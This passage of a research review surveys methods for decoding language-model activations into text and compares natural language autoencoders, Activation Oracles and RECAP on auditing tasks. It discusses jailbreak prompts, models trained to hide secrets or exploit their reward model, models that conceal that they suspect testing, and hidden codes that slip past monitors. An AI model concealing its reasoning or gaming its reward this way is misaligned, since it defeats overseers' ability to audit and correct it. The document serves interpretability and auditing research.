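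Huang and colleagues also tested prompts that trick Llama into giving dangerous instructions. They asked the decoder what the assistant was thinking about and counted how often it identified the harmful action. When the prompt disguised the request as a dream, the system identified it 50% of the time, while every other method stayed below 30%. With another disguise, removing the 16-concept limit more than tripled the system's score, so the limit had blocked information the decoder needed. Some of these successes could have come from text inversion, because the prompt still contains the harmful request in disguised form.

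The concepts are most useful for checking a surprising answer from the decoder. Llama often outputs that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked what non-numerical concepts Llama was considering, the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time. Concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier research had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the error, which also supports the decoder's answer.

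The evidence is weaker for another surprising answer. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. A concept whose description mentions legal contexts was among the most active for 48 of 50 requests. But the description also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept could be active on many texts unrelated to the law.

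### Rebuilding the activation from its description

A natural language autoencoder uses the activation itself as the target. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two language models together:

1. The decoder receives an activation h and a fixed request to describe it. It writes a text z of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor, built from the target model's early layers up to the one that produced h, reads z and outputs a vector ĥ.

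Training minimises the average squared distance between the two vectors:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

To make this number easier to interpret, they report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

For example, if two activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each has a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructions are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.8), the squared errors are 0.08 and 0.20, so their mean, L, is 0.14. The FVE is 1 − 0.14/0.5 = 0.72.

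The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the decoder's text as input and h as the correct output. The decoder needs reinforcement learning because it chooses words one at a time and the error can't be propagated back through those choices. In the open models, the decoder writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes those with lower errors more likely. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, the first becomes more likely and the third becomes less likely. A penalty keeps the decoder from drifting too far from its starting point.

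The decoder receives no question, which helps researchers who don't know what to ask. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a user who had written in English. The decoder's descriptions of the model's activations mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then found the likely cause in the training data, where someone had translated prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

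### The summaries that training starts from

An NLA still uses labels about the input text. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the target model, training was unstable and the decoder wrote nonsense, so they begin with supervised training on summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a text up to a certain token and lists the four or five features most useful to a language model for predicting what comes next. The decoder learns to produce this summary from the activation at that token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.

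This stage alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Claude is prompted to imagine what another model is thinking, so its summaries contain guesses as well as facts about the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this introduces unknown biases.

In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method on Qwen3-8B. The decoder first trains on about 50,000 examples of LatentQA questions and context prediction instead of summaries, so it also starts with labels about the text.

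*How robust are natural language autoencoders* changes the starting summaries to test how much they matter. In one experiment, every summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed". Reinforcement learning removed this sentence within 100 steps, since text that is the same in every summary doesn't help rebuild the activation.

In another experiment, Claude wrote summaries that were related to the text but false. The table compares the resulting NLA with an ordinary one. Both decode activations from Qwen2.5-7B. The last two columns show the share of each decoder's claims that Claude Opus 4.8 judged true of the text.

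| Starting summaries | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after | True claims before | True claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs reconstruct activations almost equally well, but one makes about ten times as many true claims as the other. Low reconstruction error evidently doesn't require true descriptions. Any accuracy in the ordinary NLA's descriptions comes largely from the summaries, and reinforcement learning made those descriptions less accurate.

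Even in the false summaries, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may explain much of the high FVE. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of ordinary summaries, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. These experiments used a small model, a fifth of the usual training documents and descriptions of at most 150 tokens, so larger NLAs may depend less on their starting point.

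### Do better reconstructions come with better descriptions?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks where they could predict what the activation should contain. Scores improved during reinforcement learning for all three models, but sometimes only slightly. For example, the NLA for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86% on a classification task. They note that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five tasks, so the scores can track progress during training but can't show that the NLAs reveal information unavailable from the input.

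FVE is also a poor way to compare NLAs. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE of the three throughout training but the best scores on four of the five tasks.

Chalnev compared descriptions with linear probes on the same activations, and the probes were more accurate on all six classification tasks. On film-review sentiment, the probe was right 88.5% of the time, and a language model that read the description was right 72.5%. Chalnev also gave Qwen3-8B multiplication problems with two-digit answers. A probe always recovered the first digit from the activation, but none of the 50 descriptions contained the full answer. The decoder mostly mentioned a few common numbers such as 10 and 12, so the decoder caused at least part of the failure.

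#### Right topic, wrong details

The descriptions usually get the topic right and many of the details wrong. For a text about the historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, the Opus 4.6 NLA named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. In Chalnev's experiments, a sentence in which Alice gives apples to Bob became one in which Sarah gives away marbles. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* cites figures for the Opus 4.6 NLA in which 64% of claims about the theme were true of the text, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% about other details.

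Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, so they read descriptions for their themes. Claims that recur at several token positions are more often true, and they trust those more. Deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

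False details survive training because the loss compares each reconstruction with one activation, without testing whether a rival description would have been wrong. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it incorrectly. If the decoder wrote "King Jungjong" for every text about the Joseon dynasty, the reconstructor would learn to produce the right kind of activation from that name, whether or not the original text mentioned him.

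*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured this gap on a released NLA, using its reconstructor to rank descriptions. The reconstructor's rankings drew on the real activation, which a human reader could not interpret. It ranked the activation's own description above descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It ranked the description above copies with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, this is compatible with guessing. The unaltered descriptions may also have contained errors, since the decoder wrote them.

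Dingeto checked single claims in a similar way on an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. For each claim c in a description z, the test replaces c with a false alternative and measures

grounding of c = reconstruction score of z − reconstruction score of z with c replaced

If changing "Jungjong" to another king leaves the score the same, the reconstruction didn't depend on that name. Changing the claim made a clear difference to the score for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. This is a lower bound, because the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The reconstruction score held up under paraphrasing and collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, which fits the view that the score depends mostly on the general topic.

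### Tests for hidden codes

The decoder and reconstructor could also develop a private code, in which words carry information that a human reader would miss. In some early runs without the starting summaries, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got garbled text even as the FVE rose.

To look for codes in their finished NLAs, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their order or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. These changes would break a code based on exact wording, but the FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Denamganaï got a similar result on a released NLA. Having another model reword a description worsened reconstruction by only 2.1% as much as swapping in the description of a different activation.

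Paraphrasing can't detect every kind of code, though. Suppose the decoder always writes that a story contains a mirror when it contains a key. A French translation would still mention a mirror, so the reconstructor could still infer the key.

Dingeto found codes like this in small NLAs trained on the template stories and listings. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstruction depended on some false details. Dingeto tested for a code with a second reconstructor that had never trained with the decoder. Changing a coded detail affected the original reconstruction in 53% to 89% of cases, but affected the second reconstructor's output in only 8% to 23%. True details kept their effect, so the second reconstructor wasn't simply worse.

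Templates leave a decoder few ways to vary its text, which may lead to codes that don't arise in NLAs for larger models. Swapping the reconstructor in those NLAs would be a better test for such codes than paraphrasing.

### Editing the description and auditing a model

The reconstructor also lets researchers test how editing a description changes the target model's output. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line about a starving rabbit. The NLA's description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, reconstructed vectors from the original and edited versions, and added the difference to the model's activation at that position. The intervention worked about half the time, making the model rhyme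 with "mouse" or "house" instead.

As with the injected "bread" vector, a "mouse" direction could by itself make the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt stated that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 gave even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference vector. This made the model give odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it probably affected how the model represented the reward.

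Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested without saying so. They checked these signs by varying conditions that should strengthen or weaken the suspicion. Descriptions mentioned evaluations more often for test transcripts than for ordinary use, and steering the model towards or away from the idea of being tested changed the rate as expected. Making test prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs for 26% of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified and less than 1% of real conversations. These rates are useful for comparing conditions, but they don't measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

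The most practical test was an audit of a Claude Haiku 3.5 variant that, like one of the models Shenoy and colleagues tested, exploited supposed biases in its scoring system. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that the scoring system favours this. An AI agent had to find the common cause of dozens of such habits. Without access to the training data, agents succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

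The NLA was trained only on generic text, so it did not learn the answer from documents about the biases during that training. But its decoder started as a copy of the audited model, whose weights already contained the information. The NLA also worked only at a suitable layer. Descriptions from an NLA two thirds of the way through the network included individual habits but not their cause. Agents that could search the pretraining documents describing the biases did well without an NLA, and adding one did not help.

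### Training the target model instead of the decoder

An NLA can't truthfully report a detail that the activation doesn't contain. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto first tried two remedies, and neither worked. The first was to train the target model to make its activations more like their reconstructions, but this erased details that a probe had been able to read. The second was to reward the decoder for claims on which the reconstruction depends. The reward increased but the claims didn't improve, because the decoder learned to merge and rearrange its sentences.

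Dingeto's solution is to train the target model so that chosen information stays readable. The method, RECAP, attaches simple linear predictors to one layer of the target model. They have to predict facts about the text from the activation, such as whether a given word occurred shortly before. The target model trains on the combined loss

L = L(next token) + w × L(predictors)

where w sets how much weight the predictors get. The text itself supplies the labels, so nobody has to write them. Unlike the methods above, RECAP changes what the activation contains.

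The predictors can also reach a low loss without learning to detect the words. With 512 rare words to track, they always predicted that the word was absent, which is right 99% of the time for a word that occurs in one passage out of 100. Dingeto noticed the problem only because a newly trained probe, separate from the predictors, could not detect the words. Giving the rare positive cases more weight solved it.

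On the template stories, RECAP made the chosen details perfectly readable, new decoders stated them correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. The second test used Pythia-160M and real text. With 64 chosen words, the average AUC of new probes rose from about 0.8 to between 0.97 and 0.99. The model's next-token loss increased by 0.010, which is within the noise and corresponds to about 1% less probability on the correct next token on average. With 512 words, the loss increased by 0.14 to 0.20, or roughly 13% to 18% less probability.

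The decoder's descriptions improved less than the probes did. Fewer than half of the words it stated were correct, up from 6% without RECAP. Dingeto therefore recommends treating the decoder's claims as suggestions and checking them with a probe. On Pythia, the probe ranked true claims above false ones with an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without RECAP.

This check also worked against deliberate deception. Dingeto simulated an attacker who replaces a true word in a description with the false word that lowers the reconstruction score least. This removed about 87% of the drop in score that would have revealed the false word. The RECAP probe still detected the false words with an AUC of 0.95, while a probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance.

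The benefit is limited to the chosen words. For other words, the RECAP model's probe had an AUC of 0.66, slightly below the ordinary model's 0.70. The chosen words also became harder to read within a few hundred steps of further fine-tuning unless the predictors kept training. Patching the activations at that layer hardly changed the model's behaviour, so information can be easy to read there without affecting behaviour much.

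RECAP therefore has to be applied while a model is being trained, so an auditor who receives a finished model can't use it. It also works only for facts that someone can label.

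## How decoders perform on tasks unlike their training questions

Auditors usually want to ask about things that nobody labelled in advance. Karvonen and colleagues (ICML 2026) built Activation Oracles to answer such questions and tested them on fine-tuned models whose activations were not used to train the oracles.

### A million training examples

The mixture combines three kinds of examples:

- 600,000 context prediction examples
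- 336,000 yes/no questions, 48,000 from each of seven classification datasets
- 64,000 questions from the LatentQA dataset

LatentQA therefore supplies only about 6% of the examples. The activations come from three depths of the target model (25%, 50% and 75%).

The decoder receives a single activation for two thirds of the yes/no questions, because it could easily answer many of them by text inversion if it had the whole sequence. The researchers also vary which of the last five tokens the activation comes from. The decoder generalized poorly when they always used the same position.

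Training is cheap. It took about 10 hours on one H100 processor for Qwen3-8B, and 90 processor-hours on the newer H200 for Llama-3.3-70B.

### Secrets that models had learned to keep

Three of the tests use models that Cywiński and colleagues had fine-tuned to keep a secret. The first uses 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B-IT, each of which hints at a different secret word. The model declines to reveal its word when prompted for it. The oracle then receives the activations from that prompt and the question "What is the secret word in this text?"

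The decoder named the right word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on the model's internals, which used the logit lens. About 90% of the fine-tuning data for these models was ordinary conversation, which should make the secret less conspicuous in the activations than narrower fine-tuning would.

Other copies of Gemma had been trained to treat the user as a man or as a woman, and to deny knowing the user's gender. The oracle identified the gender 97% of the time, and 99.5% when given only the last ten activations of the prompt.

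The third test concerns hidden side constraints. Copies of Llama-3.3-70B receive an extra instruction written in base64, a standard encoding of text as letters and digits. They follow the instruction but have learned not to reveal it. The oracle recovered it in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. This was the only test on which the oracle was not the best method overall, because some prompts get the model itself to reveal the constraint, as Anthropic explains in its summary of the work.

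Text inversion could also help with the side constraints, because the encoded instruction is in the prompt. An oracle that recovered the base64 string could decode it without reading the target model's interpretation of it. Anthropic's summary raises a similar worry about questions about users. The target model may represent several details about a user without inferring that the user is Irish, and an oracle could make that inference itself.

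#### Which activations the oracle receives

The score for secret words depends heavily on which activations the decoder receives. A decoder trained only on LatentQA scored 4.4% when it received all the activations from the prompt, but 21.6% when it received only the one where the assistant's turn begins. A decoder trained on the full mixture scored about the same as the latter when it received all the activations, so on this test choosing the right token helped about as much as adding 936,000 training examples. The decoder trained on the full mixture also scored higher with the single activation.

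An auditor who doesn't know the secret can't find the best token by trial and error. On the other tests, the whole sequence usually worked better than a single activation, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend it as the default.

They also wrote two questions for each secret and used the one that did better on separate validation prompts. This is modest tuning compared with the earlier methods, which used hand-optimised procedures of up to four steps.

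### Reading what fine-tuning changed

In another test, Karvonen and colleagues gave the oracle a kind of vector absent from its training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B-IT separately on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, producing six models. They then ran each fine-tuned model and its original on a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

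The oracle received the differences between the two models' activations at the first ten tokens, along with a request to describe what was happening in the text. An agent built on GPT-5 read ten of the oracle's answers and guessed what the fine-tuning was about.

A grader scored each guess from 1 to 5. Naming the right field, such as finance, earned a 2, and higher scores required noticing that something was wrong with the advice or the model. The oracle and the Activation Difference Lens, an earlier method that combines self-patching with steering, both averaged about 2. The lens needed about 100 trial runs to find a good steering strength, while the oracle needed no tuning. An agent that could only prompt the models scored slightly lower.

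Karvonen and colleagues consider a score of 2 close to the maximum because they had mixed ordinary conversations into the fine-tuning data, and only one of the six models still misbehaved noticeably outside its field. But the models continued to misbehave within their fields, so an oracle that identified "bad medical advice" from the differences could have scored 3 or more. The oracle seems to have recovered the topic but missed what was wrong with the model's answers.

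### Facts about invented people

The team also rebuilt the shuffled version of PersonaQA, in which the facts don't fit the names, with 100 people and 500 training texts about each. As in the original test, the target model processed only a sentence giving a person's name, and the oracle had to state one of the facts about that person.

On the three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for untrained self-patching to about 14% with the full training mixture. It reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracle never learned the facts, so it must either read a correct answer from the activation or guess it. Popular sports and foods are easy to guess, and training may have taught the oracle to give short, plausible answers. Testing the oracle without activations would show how much of the improvement comes from better guessing.

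The highest achievable score is unknown. The fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly, but only about 55% of yes/no questions, where guessing gives 50%. Knowledge that depends this much on the question format may not be present in the activations when the model has read only a name. Strangely, the oracles for Llama and Qwen did better on the yes/no questions than the fine-tuned models did.

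### Which parts of the mixture help

To find out what each source contributes, Karvonen and colleagues compared an untrained decoder with three trained ones. The first was trained on LatentQA alone, the second on LatentQA and the classification questions, and the third on the full mixture. The decoder trained on the full mixture scored highest in ten of twelve comparisons with different models and tests, and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two.

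On some models, a decoder trained only on LatentQA performs well. On all three kinds of secrets, it was within the margin of error of the best earlier methods that look inside the model. On Qwen3-8B, however, it did poorly on both secret words and PersonaQA, and adding the other sources greatly improved its results.

Training on the full mixture is also less sensitive to the learning rate. With LatentQA alone, the decoder scored 91% on user gender at the best learning rate and 65% at the second-best. With the full mixture, scores were similar at every learning rate except the highest. Testing LatentQA alone at a single learning rate can therefore make the dataset look much better or worse than it is.

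#### Variety or quantity?

Each step in this comparison adds more examples as well as a new kind of example. To separate the two, the researchers trained three more decoders on Qwen3-8B:

| Training data | Examples | Share from context prediction |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA and classification | 400,000 | 0% |
| All three sources, cut to the same size | 400,000 | 60% |
| All three sources | 1,000,000 | 60% |

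The decoder trained on the smaller mixture, which has only 160,000 labelled questions, did better on most of the tests than the one trained on 400,000 labelled questions. The decoder trained on the full million examples did best. Both variety and quantity of training data seem to help, at least on this model.

The control matches the number of examples but not the amount of text. The answer to a yes/no question is one word, while a context prediction target can be dozens of tokens long. The smaller mixture therefore gave the decoder many more words to learn from, which could account for some of its advantage. Context prediction was also the only source the control added, so the benefit may come from that task rather than from variety in general.

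Karvonen and colleagues also wrote 180,000 yes/no training questions about SAE features, based on about 45,000 descriptions that cost around $1,000 to generate. Training on these questions and related data made the oracle much better at describing SAE features and slightly better at some new classification tasks. Its results on the auditing tests barely improved and sometimes got slightly worse.

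#### Claude Haiku as a counterexample

On Claude Haiku 3.5, the training mixture made no measurable difference to PersonaQA. Every trained decoder scored about 35%, within the margin of error.

The recipe for Haiku differed in other ways besides training all the weights. The researchers used activations from a single layer and asked the decoder to predict only earlier text. Predicting earlier text doesn't train a decoder to read facts that the text doesn't contain, which may be why context prediction added nothing. The Haiku decoders were also sensitive to the learning rate, and sometimes a change that raised scores on yes/no questions lowered them on open ones. The result could be specific to this setup, but it shows that a larger mixture doesn't always help.

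#### Adding narrow tasks later

Bauer and colleagues tried to improve oracles with extra training on tasks like those they wanted to test. The oracles could match linear probes on these tasks but never clearly beat them. When the researchers trained on one group of tasks at a time, the oracle forgot the others, so the researchers recommend taking at least 10% of the data at every stage from other tasks. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* examines a related risk, that fine-tuning leaves an oracle with blind spots for particular concepts.

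They also warn against judging context prediction by its training loss. The loss falls steadily with more data, but the decoder may only be learning surface patterns of text that don't help on any other task.

### Three starting points for the same questions

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic compared ways of preparing a decoder before it learns to answer questions. All their decoders were for Claude Opus 4.6, and all finished with the same fine-tuning on LatentQA. They differed in what came before it:

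- Some had no preparation at all.
- Some had trained on context prediction, with between 16,000 and 3 million examples of reproducing earlier text.
- Some started from an NLA decoder, saved at one of four points in its training.

Every decoder that started from an NLA beat the one with no preparation, but more reinforcement learning didn't reliably help. A decoder trained only to write the starting summaries sometimes did better than one that was then trained with reinforcement learning to rebuild activations, so some of the benefit must come from the summaries.

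Context prediction often worked about as well as NLA training, and it is much simpler and takes much less compute. Reinforcement learning for an NLA on Gemma-3-27B took 1.5 days on 16 H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours. The full Activation Oracle recipe took 12 processor-hours for a Gemma model a third the size. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that an NLA is not currently the most practical starting point.

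Too much training on context prediction can hurt performance, though. After 2 or 3 million examples, decoders kept reproducing text instead of answering questions about a hint, even after LatentQA fine-tuning.

Simple changes to the wording of a question also shifted scores by up to 10% in either direction. For example, one test asked why the assistant had given its answer, and a reworded version asked whether it had done so out of ethical concern. Scores for the starting points were often close, so different wording could change their ranking.

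All the decoders could also confidently make up answers. When asked about a reply on how to bypass electronic locks, one decoder explained that the phrase "C4YOURSELF" was chosen to be memorable, like a brand name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that asking a question makes this worse because it gives the decoder something to build a story around. Their fine-tuning on a single, narrow dataset probably contributed too. Bauer and colleagues, who had criticised that dataset, still expect NLAs to become the better starting point once the questions improve.

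### A second test of fine-tuning differences

In October 2026, researchers at the University of Southern Denmark repeated the test on fine-tuning differences with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* reports the grades, which again range from 1 to 5 and are averaged over five runs. The researchers trained their own Activation Oracle and used an NLA that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had released. The agent in the last column could send the models up to five prompts but had no access to activations.

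| Fine-tuning data | Activation Difference Lens | Activation Oracle | NLA | Prompting only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

All three methods that use activations beat prompting, and the Activation Difference Lens has the highest average grade without any decoder training. The oracle's grade ranges from 2.00 to 4.73 across models, a much larger spread than that between the methods' averages, so three models are too few for a firm ranking. The oracle identified the financial model as unsafe in most runs, which suggests that oracles are not generally limited to a grade of 2.

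The NLA lost points partly because of its style, which comes from its training. Its descriptions usually open with a label for the genre and format of a text, such as a blog-style article, and mention the subject only in passing. The agent that read them mistook the repeated label for the main finding and missed information that the descriptions contained.

### Vectors that no text produced

The Danish team also tested the NLAs on arithmetic with activations. For example, taking the activation for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" should give something close to "queen". No model produces this combined vector while reading a text. Across four target models, the NLA's description included the expected answer 80% to 87% of the time and almost never included the subtracted word. In cases where the description of the third word alone ("woman") never mentioned the answer, 77% to 82%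 of descriptions of the combined vector still did.

A decoder trained only to describe ordinary activations can handle some kinds of vector that were not in its training data. But these cases are easy, because the answers are common words with simple relations to each other.

Decoders found it harder to describe fine-tuning differences. For most of the secret-word models, at least one of four descriptions of the difference named the word, but only at certain token positions. The best positions came before the user's message, so the test needed no special prompt. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average success rate over all positions was 9.2% on seven test words.

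The researchers then gave the NLA extra training in which some labels came from planted secrets. The reward for a description was

reward = −2 × (1 − cosine similarity) + 1 if it contains the right word

where the similarity is between the original vector and the one rebuilt from the description. A description with a similarity of 0.8 that names the word gets −0.4 + 1 = 0.6. One with a similarity of 0.9 that omits it gets only −0.2. The training data had six secret words, along with answers from the word arithmetic.

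The rate rose from 9.2% to 35.8% on the seven test words, which were not among the six. The NLA rarely named a word that belonged to a different model, so it had not just learned to list likely nouns. The rate rose only from 5.9% to 10.0% with Gemma-3-12B. Combining activation reconstruction with labels from planted properties can help, but how much depends on the model.

Bazzani and Mossing found a similar weakness in an NLA trained on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B. It named some secret words more reliably from activations at earlier layers, which it had never trained on, than from those at layer 24. An NLA that received 28 layers at once did better on these words and on concepts injected at layer 12.

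They also averaged activations over several tokens so that one description could cover a longer stretch of text. Averaging made secret words harder to find, because the word is most visible at a single token, but it made invented facts easier to find, because signs that the model is making something up are present throughout the false passage. The signal faded once the average extended beyond that passage.

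### When the altered model has changed too much

A decoder can work on an altered model only while that model's activations remain similar enough to the original's. The Danish team measured how well an NLA trained on the original model could rebuild activations from fine-tuned copies. For Qwen2.5-7B and two Gemma models, light fine-tuning worsened reconstruction little or not at all, and sometimes improved it slightly. For Llama-3.3-70B, the fraction of variance explained fell by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts about the secret word.

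The NLA became unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model trained on more than 5.5 trillion additional tokens. A decoder that works on lightly fine-tuned models may not work on a model that has gone through a developer's full training process.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which tests oracles on differences from small models with planted quirks, argues that results also depend strongly on how the models learned those quirks. Its grader counts an answer as correct if it suggests the right topic. To see how often answers pass by chance, the researchers checked answers about one model against another model's quirk. At the earlier of two layers in one model, up to 6.4% of answers matched the wrong quirk, nearly all because of a single prompt about intelligent machines. None did at the later layer.

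### Does the model think it is being tested?

In the tests so far, the hidden property stays the same for every prompt. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, created one that varies from prompt to prompt. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to print the symbol § in its answer whenever it classifies a prompt as a test, and to leave that classification out of its reasoning. The presence or absence of the symbol labels each prompt.

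They built an Activation Oracle from the original Qwen, which had never learned what the symbol means. The oracle was given an activation from just before the altered model began to reason, and was asked whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. The table gives the median AUC for predicting the symbol across four sets of prompts. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| Method | Median AUC |
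|---|---|
| Qwen without the oracle training | 0.580 |
| Activation Oracle | 0.632 |
| Best linear probe | 0.661 |
| Jacobian Lens | 0.717 |

The Jacobian Lens translates an activation into words by estimating its average effect on the model's later output. It needs no training questions and did best on these tasks. Training raised the oracle's score by only about 0.05 over the same model without that training. The oracle did no better than chance on one of the four sets.

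All these figures are somewhat inflated, because Donnelly and colleagues picked the best of several versions of each method (18 for the oracle) by its score on these same prompts. The label is also imperfect, because the altered model prints § mainly for prompts that look like exam questions and often omits it for the harmful requests that the original Qwen identified as possible tests. Still, no method was reliable even on exam questions, which should be the easier case.

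### More training can make some answers worse

Bazzani and Mossing tracked several abilities during NLA training, averaging over 12 runs on Qwen3-8B. All the scores rose sharply during the first 100 of 500 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at naming secret words and injected concepts, but they got worse at mentioning the technique behind a mathematical answer and at revealing when a book was written, even though their reconstructions continued to improve.

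Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details useful to an auditor may do little to improve the reconstruction, so the decoder gradually replaces them with details that improve it more. A developer who tracks only reconstruction error would not notice this change.

They also tried rewarding claims that Claude Opus 4.8 judged true and penalising those it judged false. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague, because vague claims are rarely false. Adding the reward only for the last 50 steps made the claims more accurate without making them vague, but the NLAs became less sensitive to injected concepts.

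### Behaviour that nobody planted

A planted secret is a favourable case for a decoder because the secret word appears nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor only has to look for a concept that doesn't belong. Karvonen and colleagues make this point in *Would this change your answer?*, where a detail of the prompt usually caused the behaviour. An auditor learns nothing new from a description that mentions the detail unless it also identifies the detail as the cause.

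SAEs helped no more there than the Activation Oracle and the NLA. The result held for two target models and for predictors from three companies. Having Claude Fable 5 optimise each tool's prompts and settings overnight didn't help either.

They also re-examined case studies published by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, such as the reply in Russian to an English message. In each of the four cases they examined, Claude Opus needed only a description of the behaviour to guess the cause that the NLA had revealed. The NLA was therefore not the only way to arrive at the idea, though its evidence can still help support such a guess.

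### What has been tested

No published study appears to have trained decoders on all the main sources of supervision with the same target model, budget and tests. The runs by Bauer and colleagues come closest. They had equal budgets, but varied only the questions, the text for context prediction and the way activations enter the decoder. Nobody seems to have compared an NLA, a decoder trained on measured interventions and an Activation Oracle under the same conditions.

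The table lists results by source and kind of generalization. The scores come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the sources. A dash marks a combination with no known published result for an activation decoder. Most results for planted properties come from models that report on themselves.

The last column covers only altered versions of the model that the decoder trained on. A decoder needs further training to read an unrelated model, as with the adapters in *Universal Activation Verbalizer*. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) similarly uses adapters to bring SAE features from two smaller models into a decoder for a 27-billion-parameter model.

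| Source of training targets | New items | New question types | New kinds of vector | Altered models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (self-patching) | Not applicable | 60–80% on game states (guessing: 50%) | 30–36% hit rate on SAE features | About 5% on PersonaQA |
| LatentQA questions | 92–100% on hidden personas | 39–90% on facts about a subject | Weaker than a predictive concept decoder on steered activations | 4–22% on secret words, depending on the tokens |
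| Activation Oracle mixture | 80–99% on trained tasks | 84–93% on three yes/no tasks | 2.0 to 3.2 out of 5 on fine-tuning differences | 21% on secret words, 14% on PersonaQA (open models) |
| Context prediction, then questions about users | – | Level with a LatentQA decoder on two user attributes | Better than a LatentQA decoder on steered activations | – |
| Descriptions of SAE features | 76 out of 100 for agreement | – | 50 out of 100 on whole activations, 32 on differences | – |
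| Measured effects of patching | 49–64% exact predictions | – | – | – |
| Planted concepts and behaviours | 43–96% detection of new concepts | About 1.2 out of 5 | 91% for similar vectors, 1% for dissimilar ones | Behaviour found in 59% of AuditBench runs |
| Rebuilding the activation (NLA) | 60–80% of variance explained | Not applicable (no question) | 80–87% on word arithmetic | 9% on secret words, 36% after extra training |
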